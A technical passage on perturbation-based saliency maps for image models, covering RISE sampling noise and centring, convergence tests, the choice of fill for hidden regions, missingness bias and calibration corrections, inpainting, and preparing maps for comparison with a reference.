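With 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image on the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds on Faster R-CNN, regardless of how many detections it had to explain. In the pointing game on MSCOCO, D-RISE hit the annotated box for 97% of YOLOv3's detections, compared with 73% for the plain gradient and 52% for Grad-CAM. The comparison favours D-RISE somewhat, because the other two methods explained only the class probability, not the position of the box.

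A more telling test used a detector with a deliberately introduced flaw. During training, a blue dot marked the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When the experimenters moved the dot to an empty part of the scene, the detector reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

### Grid size, smoothing and segmentation

For some pictures the team used a finer grid of 30 by 30 and got more "speckles", because a finer grid needs more masks. Sakowicz saw the same trade-off in classifiers. Maps from grids with fewer than six cells per side settled quickly but were coarse, while those from grids with more than twelve per side stayed noisy unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. On 200 ImageNet photographs with $p = 0.5$ and 4,000 masks, RISE's pointing accuracy rose from 71% with a 16-cell grid to 86% with an 81-cell grid.

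Small cells can also cut an object into pieces that the network no longer recognises. To show this, Sakowicz drew cells by hand around each fish in a photograph of goldfish, then split the cell containing the most important fish. The peak of the map moved to another fish, even though the photograph and the network were the same. The random shifts in RISE reduce this effect because they move the cell borders from mask to mask.

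Several later methods replace the squares. Sakowicz used irregular polygons, which improved the deletion score of ResNet50 maps by about 7% on the full validation set but slightly lowered the pointing accuracy. Interpolation in ordinary RISE ties the amount of blur to the cell size, and setting the two separately mattered more than using polygons.

Other variants base their masks on the content of the image. D-CLOSE, a method for object detectors from *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023), divides the image into superpixels at several levels of detail and hides random sets of them. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar method, D-MFPP, tests it on images from robot workplaces, and finds it a promising alternative to D-RISE when only a few masks can be used. Because superpixels differ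 from image to image, these methods need new masks for each one, whereas one set of RISE masks fits any image of the same size.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of these ingredients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They removed pixels in two orders for each map, least important first and most important first, and scored the map by the difference between the average outputs, so higher is better. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, the formula hardly mattered. RISE scored 25.6%, a linear fit 25.8% and the version with SHAP's weights 24.0%. RISE fell to 22.9% with 400 masks and 16.0% with 50. The linear fit fell to 6.8% with 50 masks, as expected, because it had to estimate 49 coefficients and a constant from 50 measurements.

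Averaged over all sampling schemes, RISE scored 15.9% when all pixels in a square cell shared one value, 17.6% when smoothing gave each pixel its own value, and 18.8% when superpixels also replaced the squares. A comparison of RISE and LIME as published may therefore be largely a comparison of squares and superpixels.

Superpixels score better, but they have a drawback for a reference map. Their borders follow edges in the image, so the map will too, whether or not the network uses those edges. An explanation that traces outlines would then agree with the reference for a reason unrelated to the network. Square cells at random positions don't favor image edges in this way.

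### How large the sampling error is

Take two cells, $i$ and $j$, that have no effect on the output. Their true scores are equal, so any difference between them in the map is noise. If each cell is simply visible or hidden, independently of the others, the difference is

$$\hat R_i-\hat R_j=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n\,(M_{ni}-M_{nj})$$

A mask contributes only if it shows one of the two cells and hides the other, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. It then adds or subtracts its score $f_n$. The average square of a contribution is therefore $2p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, and since the contributions average zero, this is also their variance. Adding up $N$ of them and dividing by $(pN)^2$ gives

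$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_i-\hat R_j)\approx\frac{2(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{pN}$$

For scores near 0.9, with $p = 0.5$ and 8,000 masks, the variance is about 0.0002 and the standard deviation 0.014. Halving the noise takes four times as many masks. (Interpolated masks vary less than binary ones, which shrinks both the noise and the real differences.)

An error of 0.014 is harmless if a single cell contains the only dog in the picture, because that cell's score exceeds an irrelevant cell's by 0.4. But in the earlier example, where the dog covers ten cells and the model needs to see only one of them, the error is much larger than the gap of about 0.0008. The formula also explains the speckles. It doesn't include the grid size, so a finer grid adds no noise to the difference between two cells, but it divides the object among more cells, so each has a smaller effect.

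The variance depends on the average squared score and not on how much the scores vary. A network that returned exactly 0.9 for every mask would still produce a blotchy map, for the same reason that cell B came out too high in the hand calculation. The remedy is to subtract the average score $\bar f$ from every $f_n$ before weighting the masks:

$$\hat C_i=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n-\bar f)\,M_{ni}$$

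Centring the scores reduces $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ in the variance to $\mathrm{Var}(f)$. If the scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise falls from 0.014 to 0.0016 with no extra runs. In the hand calculation, the average score is 0.5 and the centred values are 0.35 for A, −0.15 for B, −0.35 for C and −0.05 for D, which puts D back above B.

Subtracting the average from the scores before computing the map reduces the noise, whereas subtracting it from the finished map, as in the identity for the RISE score, leaves the noise unchanged. Both give the same expected values, $(1-p)(m_i^{+}-m_i^{-})$. CorrRISE, a variant for face recognition from *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023), bases its map on correlation instead of a weighted average, so it subtracts the mean automatically.

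Centring also prevents an error when a study compares networks. Researchers may save time by using the same set of masks for every network. Cells that those masks happen to leave visible too often then score too high in every raw RISE map, so the maps look more alike than they should. Even a network with random weights would share part of the pattern.

A related technique pairs each mask with its negative, which shows whatever the mask hides. At $p = 0.5$, every cell is then visible in exactly half the runs. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposed this for Shapley values and proved that it reduces the variance of one estimator under a condition on the model, even after accounting for the doubled runs. *Shapley Values* (2025) proved a benefit for KernelSHAP itself, and in its worked example 256 samples gave very accurate estimates on average.

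The advantage does not carry over fully to RISE. If $f$ and $f'$ are the scores for a mask and its negative, the variance of the difference between two cells becomes $\mathbb{E}[(f-f')^2]/N$. This equals the variance after centring if the two scores are unrelated, but it can be twice as large if one tends to be high when the other is low, as with a single compact object. Centring is therefore the safer default for RISE.

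Masks can also be chosen to cover the possibilities more evenly than random sampling does. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) draw masks from a sequence designed for this, and report explanations as good as or better than those of existing methods with at most half the runs. But their method measures the share of the output's variance that involves each region, so it doesn't estimate the RISE map. Because that share is never negative, it can't show whether a region raises or lowers the score.

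### Do RISE maps converge?

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested whether independent runs of RISE produce similar maps. They applied it to ResNet50 with the original grid and $p = 0.5$, but with 32,768 masks instead of 8,000, and ran it three times per image with independent masks. They counted a map as converged if the distance between every two of the three runs, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixels, was below 2,000. The maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. For one of those 389, a photograph of a bull mastiff, some pairs of runs were still too far apart at 8,000 masks.

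In one failure, the photograph showed several goldfish. At $p = 0.5$, the three maps differed visibly and the distances never came close to the threshold. At $p = 0.1$, the maps converged, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. In a wider search on the same photograph, the maps failed to converge at $p = 0.5$, $0.7$ and $0.9$. Brunke and colleagues suggest that when half the image is visible, at least one fish nearly always shows, so every mask scores high.

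The ten-cell dog has the same structure, and the calculation confirms the points above. The table gives the gap between a dog cell and an irrelevant cell, and its standard deviation, for 32,768 masks.

| | True gap | Noise, raw scores | Noise, centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.0008 | 0.0070 | 0.0002 |
| $p = 0.1$ | 0.28 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

At $p = 0.5$ with raw scores, the noise is nine times the gap, so three runs would give three unrelated maps. Lowering $p$ to 0.1 increases the noise, but it makes the gap several hundred times larger. Centring the scores would also have made the map stable at $p = 0.5$, by reducing the noise to a quarter of the gap. Brunke and colleagues used the raw formula, so an unknown share of their 611 failures may be due to noise that a user can remove without extra computation.

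The figure of 389 also depends on the threshold, which was set at the peak of the histogram of distances for the 1,000 images and confirmed by eye to give good results. If the histogram has a long upper tail, as is usual for distances, more than half the images lie above its peak. The 39% pass rate would then be low partly because of where the threshold was set, so it should not be read as an absolute rate of success.

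Sakowicz found almost the opposite with fewer masks. Across all 50,000 validation photographs, three runs of 8,000 masks on ResNet50 gave maps with an average structural similarity of 0.9996, where 1 means identical. This overstates how similar the maps are, because structural similarity includes small constants to prevent division by zero, and on nearly flat maps these push the result towards 1 whatever the pattern. Raw RISE maps of a shoal of goldfish are nearly flat. Sakowicz also notes that the similarity increases with $p$ and would be perfect at $p = 1$, where nothing is hidden and the map contains no information.

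Brunke and colleagues also tried finer grids, which made individual animals stand out more clearly in the maps. Agreement between runs fell for a photograph of Yorkshire terriers but rose for one of pugs, and they found no rule linking the best grid to the size of the object. For images whose maps had converged, they then filled the hidden regions with black, grey, white, the average colour or a strong blur. Changing the fill altered how many people the map highlighted in one photograph, and in another it moved the highlighted area from a bird's left wing to its feet.

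The ranking of methods was also unstable. They ran a deletion test on a RISE map and a Grad-CAM map of the same image. For a photograph of a flamingo, RISE did better when the removed pixels were replaced with blur, and Grad-CAM did better when they were replaced with the average colour. Grad-CAM also did better with blur if the least important pixels were removed first. Under identical settings, Grad-CAM did better on a photograph of a chimpanzee and RISE on one of a beacon, but this is weaker evidence of instability, since each method may really explain one of the images better.

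They concluded that perturbation methods are unreliable for understanding such networks and that "the current available methods should not be used in practice". This conclusion covers two problems, disagreement between runs and disagreement between fillings. The first is sampling error, which a user can measure, reduce and report. If a map is still too noisy at the end of the budget, the user can declare it unresolved, which is more useful than presenting noise as a clean-looking heatmap. Adding masks does not reduce the disagreement between fillings, because each filling defines a different quantity, so the user needs reasons for choosing one.

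Lowering $p$ until the map is stable can make the true differences stand out from the noise, but it also changes the definition of the map. If a study picks $p$ separately for each image, its reference means something different for each one. Sakowicz advises keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells visible, and $p$ should be chosen before anyone looks at the maps.

### A checking procedure

A convenient way to measure the stability of a RISE map is to correlate maps computed from independent sets of masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, reports that the average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. A second measure, the self-consistency of the estimate, reached 1.00 over the same range. It presumably compares each partial map with the final map from the same masks. If so, it must end at 1.00 however noisy the final map is, and detecting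 that noise requires independent masks.

A user can estimate the number of masks needed for a given stability from one such correlation, $r$. The noise variance is inversely proportional to $N$ while the true differences stay the same, so $r/(1-r)$ grows in proportion to $N$. Given a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks, this rule predicts 0.06 at 32 masks, which matches the reported figure. A correlation of 0.95 would require about 9,200 masks.

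A high correlation over the whole map can still leave the order of the top regions uncertain. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ran two estimators of Shapley values 50 times on each input and tested which ranks were stable. At the 5% level, the tests could not verify even the most important feature on more than a quarter of the inputs. A claim that a network relied "mainly" on one region depends on that top rank being stable.

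The following procedure needs no more runs than an ordinary RISE map until step 5.

1. Fix the output, $p$, the grid, the smoothing, the filling and the number of masks before looking at any map, and write them down.
2. Test the code on a linear function, where the right answer is known. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that RISE then reduces to gradient times input, apart from a constant factor and an added constant. With hidden inputs set to zero, a weight $a_i$ and an input $x_i$ should give a centred score of $(1-p)\,a_i x_i$.
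3. Divide the masks into ten independent batches, for instance 800 each out of 8,000. Compute a centred map for each batch and average the ten to get the final map. For every region, the standard deviation over the batches divided by $\sqrt{10}$ is the standard error.
4. Average the first five batches and the last five separately, and correlate the two half-maps. If the correlation is $r$, two full maps from fresh masks should correlate at about $2r/(1+r)$. A reference that cannot reproduce itself cannot fairly be used to mark down another explanation for failing to match it.
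5. If the correlation is too low, use the rule above to estimate how many more masks the map needs, and add them if the budget allows. Do not change $p$ or the grid to make the map settle.
6. Before claiming that one region matters more than another, compute their difference in each batch and compare its average with its standard error. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, and a 5% test would find about 59 false differences among them if all the cells were equal, so correct for the number of comparisons.
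7. Repeat the analysis on a sample of images with a coarser and a finer grid, and with a lower and a higher $p$. Report these maps as answers to different questions, and do not average them into the reference.
8. Report the stability of every image, including those that failed. Dropping them silently would bias the study towards pictures with one compact object, because pictures in which several regions can each support the prediction are the hardest to resolve.

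## Choosing what replaces the hidden regions

A convolutional network that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs a value for each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers. Hiding a region therefore means replacing its values with others, so the change in the output measures the difference between the region and its replacement.

Take a model of two pixels, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At $x = (0.2, 0.9)$ the output is 1.5. Hiding one pixel at a time changes it as follows:

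| Replacement value | Hiding $x_1$ | Hiding $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Mid-grey, 0.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| White, 1 | +2.4 | +0.1 |

With black, both pixels support the output and the second matters more. With mid-grey, the first pixel matters more and counts against the output. With white, both count against it. All six numbers are correct, because replacing a pixel $x_i$ of weight $a_i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by $a_i(x_i - b_i)$, which depends on the difference between the pixel and its replacement as well as on the weight. The gradient is (3, 1) whatever the replacement, so it can disagree with a masking map even in this noise-free example, where both methods work perfectly.

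A pixel that already equals its replacement gets a score of zero, even if its weight is large. Black is therefore a bad replacement color for the photograph with the black sheep, for the same reason that gradient times input misses a black ball.

### The candidates

| Replacement | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black, or the average colour after preprocessing) | Simple, repeatable, keeps nothing of the region | Leaves sharp edges; has little effect on regions of the same colour |
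| Grey or the average colour | Lies near the middle of the range | The same, for grey regions |
| Noise or random colours | Favours no single colour | Looks like no photograph; adds randomness to the map |
| Blur | Leaves no hard-edged hole | Keeps some of the evidence |
| Values from other images or data rows | Every value is real | The combination may be impossible |
| Generated content | The whole picture can look natural | The generator may put the evidence back |
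| Nothing, by deleting patches | Needs no filling | Works only in networks that accept missing patches |

When the replacement values come from other data, researchers usually draw many of them and average the model's outputs. This gives the same result as filling in the average value if the model is linear, but generally not otherwise, because the output for an average colour can differ from the average output over many colours.

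How much blur removes depends on its strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a blur 20 pixels wide that destroys fine detail but largely preserves a region's average colour. If a network recognises oranges by their colour, such a blur removes very little of the information it uses. The same work also rotates a region's hue to its complement while keeping the brightness pattern. A replacement can therefore test one property of a region, such as its colour, instead of the region as a whole.

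Removing the evidence and keeping the picture close to normal data are separate aims, and a filling can fail at both. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven fillings on a ResNet50 and finds that some push the picture much further from normal data than others. Some of the fillings were also not neutral, because the network assigned them to a class with high confidence even when they were shown on their own.

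### Lost evidence or a strange picture

Masking part of an image can lower a classifier's score because it removes evidence or because the edited image is unlike the training data, and we can't tell which from the score alone. For example, if covering a patch of grass with grey halves the probability of "sheep", the network may have used the grass. But its output may also mean little if its training images included nothing similar to a grey square in a field. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) apply this out-of-distribution objection to RISE, occlusion and LIME in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. They cite the finding that a classifier of handwritten digits can give a prediction with 91% confidence for an image of pure noise.

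This kind of distortion doesn't change the ranking of cells if it lowers the output by an amount that depends only on how many cells the mask hides. It then shifts every cell's leave-one-out score, Shapley value or RISE score equally. But the ranking can change if the distortion depends on which cells the mask hides. For example, a grey square makes a sharp edge on snow and almost none on a road. The distortion can also be so large that the network gives the same answer to every masked picture, leaving no differences to measure.

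Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, gave a vision transformer a brain scan in which it correctly detected a tumour. It still detected the tumour when they showed it only some of the relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view, its answer changed to "healthy". A masking map would mark those irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour. Masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" across scans, even when it spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

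Such a systematic shift in predictions, caused by the masking itself, is called missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If $p_k$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of masked images, the bias is

$$\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If a model classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The measure is easy to compute, but it uses only the totals. If masking changed as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy, the bias would be zero and the maps would still be wrong. Some shift is also legitimate, because a model should predict "healthy" more often when the tumour is hidden.

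### Convolutional networks and transformers

The term comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, who compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and painted the removed patches black for the ResNet. A transformer processes a list of patches, each labelled with its position. The list can have any length, so for ViT-S they deleted the removed patches from it.

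When half the patches were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S still predicted the whole range of classes. Even when the least salient patches were removed first, the ResNet's predictions soon changed, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. When ViT-S's prediction changed, it was usually to a related class.

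Filling the hidden regions with the average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel did not help, as the results were close to those for black. Blur reduced the ResNet's bias but did not remove it, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the subject of a picture they had blurred completely.

They then computed LIME maps with eight filling colours and checked whether the same patches ranked highest. For the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed little more than random maps would. The maps for ViT-S necessarily agreed perfectly, because its patches were deleted and no colour entered the calculation. This agreement shows that the ViT-S maps don't depend on an arbitrary choice of colour, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

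The comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches blacked out, and found more bias than with deletion but much less than in the ResNet, so a good part of the advantage comes from the network itself. Built-in support for missing inputs also doesn't guarantee that leaving them out reduces bias. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a tree-based method for tabular data that accepts missing values, had more bias on two medical datasets when they left values out than when they filled in averages.

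Deleting patches is still the best option where possible, but it doesn't work with convolutional networks, and it requires access to the model's code, which rules out commercial models behind an interface. Training the ResNet on pictures with half their patches missing also reduced its bias, but the explanations then apply to the retrained network rather than the original.

### Correcting the outputs

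Another approach keeps the filling and corrects the model's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that masking makes classifiers less well calibrated, and propose a correction called ReCalX. It divides all the class scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. ReCalX uses ten temperatures, one for each tenth of the range from nothing hidden to everything hidden. To fit each temperature, the researchers masked 200 labelled photographs in ten ways each and chose the value that made the model's probabilities best fit the true labels.

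The table gives the largest calibration error across all masking levels, measured on at least 5,000 new photographs. SigLIP is a model that matches images with text labels.

| Network | Zeros: before, after | Blur: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418, 0.013 | 0.416, 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377, 0.010 | 0.071, 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262, 0.008 | 0.037, 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201, 0.030 | 0.055, 0.010 |

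Filling the hidden regions with blur disturbed three of the networks far less than filling them with zeros, but it was no better on ResNet50, so a filling that works well for one model may not suit another. Fitting a single temperature on intact photographs, the usual practice, did not solve the problem, and with zeros it raised the transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.306.

Decker and colleagues also explain how calibration enters an importance score. Let $V(S)$ be the reduction in the model's average loss over a dataset when the regions in $S$ become visible. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

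$$V(S) = D(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term is the gap between the true class frequencies and the model's prediction when everything is hidden. The second is the information that the masked prediction carries about the label, and the third is the masked prediction's calibration error. Only the second is about evidence in the visible regions, so two fillings that preserve the same information can yield different importance scores if the other two terms differ.

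This result concerns averages over a dataset. For the map of a single image, the paper proves only that, with probability $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference from the map of a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound does not restrict them any further.

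The evidence for better maps is therefore experimental. On a dataset of electricity prices, removing the three features ranked highest after ReCalX and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking. Maps of ImageNet photographs also changed less when the researchers altered the input slightly, although a less confident model could produce steadier maps that are no more accurate. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), reports that the correlation between DenseNet's Shapley maps and human attention maps rose from 0.164 to 0.240. This is evidence that the maps became more plausible to people, but not that they became more faithful to the model.

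ReCalX never changes the model's top class for a masked image. If masking turns "tumour" into "healthy", the prediction stays "healthy" and only becomes less certain. ReCalX also barely changes some reference maps. In a two-class model, dividing the scores by $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$. Every mask in a leave-one-out map hides the same amount, so they all get the same $T$ and the ranking of regions by log-odds doesn't change. RISE masks vary in how much they hide, but not by much. On a 7 by 7 grid with $p = 0.5$, about 85% of them hide between 40% and 60% of the cells and so share two temperatures.

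MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, replaces the scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, which can change the predicted class. They fit the matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's own prediction for the intact one, which requires no labels. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, and each fit took at most five seconds. They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, with a separate correction for each level of masking. It often left less bias than retraining the whole model, though retraining did better on the brain scans. With a single correction for all levels, MCal usually left more bias than retraining.

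After MCal corrected the model, LIME and SHAP also found patches that, on their own, better preserved the prediction. This supports MCal less than it seems to, because MCal trains the model to keep its original answer when patches disappear, so almost any choice of patches should preserve the prediction better if the corrected model does the scoring. The correction also scales badly with the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ contain just over a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler matrix to avoid overfitting. The resulting map also describes the model together with its correction, which matters when auditing a model that is deployed without the correction.

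Qiu and colleagues give strange images less weight. They multiply each masked image's probability by an "inlier score", which is 1 if the image looks as normal as the original and 0 if it looks no more normal than a fully grey one. In RISE, a confident prediction on a bizarre image therefore contributes little to the map. But the score measures how closely the image's internal features resemble those of the best-matching class. A masked picture that shows only ordinary grass may resemble no class, and so count as abnormal merely because the evidence is missing. A low output could therefore still mean either that the mask hid the evidence or that the image looks unnatural.

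### Painting in something plausible

To keep masked images from looking unnatural, a generative model can fill the hidden regions with content that fits the surroundings, which is called inpainting. In some fields, this also clarifies what it means for a feature to be absent. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which is surely closer to the absence of a lesion than a black square is.

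Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, added inpainting to LIME. Using a photograph that the network labelled "band-aid", they first filled hidden superpixels in eight simple ways, including black and various average and median colours. None of the resulting maps ranked the plaster first. A fill colour can resemble what it covers, and a superpixel cut along an object's outline preserves the object's shape. Their method, LILI, fills the superpixels using an inpainting network called LaMa, and its map ranked the plaster first.

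One measure of realism is the distance between the explained network's internal activations for real photographs and for edited ones. A lower distance means more realistic edits. In a comparison of 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 edited ones, the distance was 6.7 for the inpainting network LaMa, 30.5 for the superpixel's average colour, and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older inpainting network. So inpainting can be less realistic than a flat colour. A low distance isn't enough to make a replacement suitable, because an inpainter that restored every photograph perfectly would score best and hide nothing.

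When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, slivers of red remained at the edges of the mask, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. They had to widen the mask by a few pixels to prevent this. *Back to the Baseline* reports a similar problem with diffusion models, where the reconstructed image kept the same content and it was hard to separate the inpainter's influence from that of the model under study.

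LILI improved map quality only modestly. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 photographs to the area its map ranked highest and checked how well the network still recognised the class. LILI's average score was −1.82 at its best setting, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME (lower is better), but scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than a full point. LILI's maps were also slightly less repeatable, with agreement between runs of 0.85 compared with 0.89, and took about 12 seconds each instead of 4. Lindl and colleagues suspect that repeatability suffers because what LaMa paints into one region depends on which other regions are missing.

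### True to the model or true to the data

A good inpainter fills a gap with what probably belongs there, given the rest of the picture. If red slivers of rose hips are still visible, it will probably fill the gap with rose hips. Inpainting therefore makes the picture more realistic, but it also changes what the map measures.

Statisticians have argued about this change for years, mostly over tabular data. Marginal replacement, also called interventional, draws the hidden values $X_{\bar S}$ from the data without regard to the visible values $x_S$:

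$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional replacement, also called observational, draws them only from cases that match what is visible:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that marginal replacement breaks the links between features and gives credit only to those the model uses, which is why people call it "true to the model". In the earlier example, conditional replacement gave credit to the dog's lead even though the model ignored it. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum think this confuses association with causation, and that they recommend marginal replacement for almost all purposes.

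The argument for conditional replacement is that the model's behaviour on impossible inputs doesn't matter. Suppose a model predicts 10 times the difference between a patient's weight in February and in January. For a patient who weighs 90 kg in both months, it predicts zero. If the average patient weighs 70 kg, replacing January's weight with the average raises the prediction to 200, and replacing February's lowers it to −200. Both features look very important, even though the prediction stays near zero for any patient whose weight is steady. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whom Sarpong and Commey cite for the opposing side, object to such inflated scores for correlated features. They call for conditional replacement in risk management. In this example, it would replace either weight with about 90 kg and give both features a score near zero.

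*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither kind of replacement is always right and that the choice should depend on the application. That seems correct, and for a reference used to judge faithfulness, the example of the lead favours marginal replacement. The patient's inflated scores are awkward, but they accurately reflect two large weights in the model.

How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the summary. A leave-one-out map gives zero to a region the model doesn't use under either kind of replacement, because everything the model does use stays visible. The lead gets credit only from masks that show it and hide the dog, and both RISE and Shapley values use such masks.

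Conditional replacement is also hard to do well. Oh approximated it on tabular data by drawing replacements from similar rows. In a test with two correlated features, this reduced the share of known interactions the method recovered to 0.79 for random forests and 0.84 for XGBoost. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that keeps marginal replacement but allows only combinations that could occur in the data. This requires a good model of which combinations are possible.

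MCal is also partly a conditional method. It learns to predict the model's output on the whole input from a masked copy. A perfect predictor would return the model's average output over all the complete inputs consistent with the visible part, as conditional replacement does. So a researcher who adopts MCal or inpainting only to avoid strange images may also, without noticing, start assigning importance to regions that the model ignores.

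Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go furthest in keeping to real data. They hold that an explanation is valid only if it uses real data points, and their method, DFAX, never runs the model on an altered input. It takes a dataset with the model's predictions and scores each feature of the case being explained by how common its value is among cases that the model put in the same class, compared with all other cases. A word that appears in many reviews classed as positive and in few of the others gets a high score.

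On ten datasets of tables, text and small images, DFAX averaged a deletion score of 0.324, compared with 0.460 for the next best method (lower is better). Its average insertion score was 0.771, compared with 0.661 (higher is better). Both scores require running the model on inputs with features replaced by random noise. Li and Ting answer that their rule applies to building an explanation, not to testing it. But anyone who considers the model's behaviour on such inputs irrelevant has little reason to trust these scores.

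DFAX is seriously limited because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Each switch is then on equally often in the "yes" and "no" cases, so DFAX scores both zero, even though they alone determine the answer. Every method that only observes predictions on unedited data also has a deeper problem. If dogs and leads always appear together in the data, a model that detects dogs and a model that detects leads make identical predictions on every real photograph, so DFAX must give them the same explanation. To tell the models apart, someone has to edit a photograph to show a dog without its lead.

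### Settling on a replacement

No filling is safe for every model, so a study should test its candidate fillings on the model in question before computing any maps. One test is to run the model on a fully hidden picture. If the filling alone gets a probability of 0.9 for "maze", the Shapley values in a reference map for a photograph of a maze can add up to at most 0.1, which leaves the map almost nothing to explain. Another test is to mask a few hundred pictures at the intended rate and count the predicted classes, as Jain and colleagues did. If the predictions concentrate on one or two classes, the study should reject the filling or at least correct for its effect.

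If patches can't be deleted, it is useful to test both a flat colour and a strong blur, because a flat colour removes the evidence but looks strange, while blur looks less strange but leaves some evidence behind. A region that ranks high under both is less likely to do so because of either fault. If a region ranks high only under the flat colour, the network may have responded to the hard edges, or it may use the region's overall colour, which blur preserves. Repeating the test with a colour close to the region's own can help separate these explanations, because it makes the edges faint. If the region's score stays high, the network was probably using the texture or shape.

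## Comparing another explanation with the reference map

Once a team has defined its reference, chosen how to fill masked regions and run enough masks, it can measure how well a Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients map agrees with the reference map. The two maps will usually differ in resolution and in how they treat negative scores, and they may explain different outputs. Each of these differences can lower the measured agreement even if both maps are correct, so most of the work is resolving them before computing a correlation.

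### Preparing the two maps

1. **Explain the same output.** For Grad-CAM, this is the class score. If the explanation needs a baseline, use the reference's filling. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zero to the mean could reverse the sign of most features. The two explanations should also be of the same kind. *GRANITE* (2026) doesn't count it as disagreement when one explanation covers a single prediction and the other a whole model, or when one scores single features and the other groups.

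2. **Score the same regions.** Reduce the finer map to the resolution of the coarser one. Stretching a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map over 50,176 pixels adds no information, and it makes a correlation look as if it rests on far more evidence than it does. Integrated Gradients divides the change in output among the pixels, so add up the pixel scores within each region. With superpixels of unequal size, sums and averages can give different rankings, because a large region of weak pixels may have the largest sum and the smallest average.

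3. **Treat negative scores alike.** Pool the pixels before removing any signs. A region with two pixels scored +3 and −3 has a total of 0, but a total of 6 if the signs go first. Then match the reference to what the explanation can express. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so do the same to the reference. A plain gradient map usually shows only sizes, so compare it with the sizes of the reference scores. For example, if the reference is (0.5, 0.1, −0.4) and the gradient map is (5, 1, 4), their rank correlation is 0.5 with the sign left in and 1 without it. A raw RISE map needs its average output subtracted first, since its zero has no meaning.

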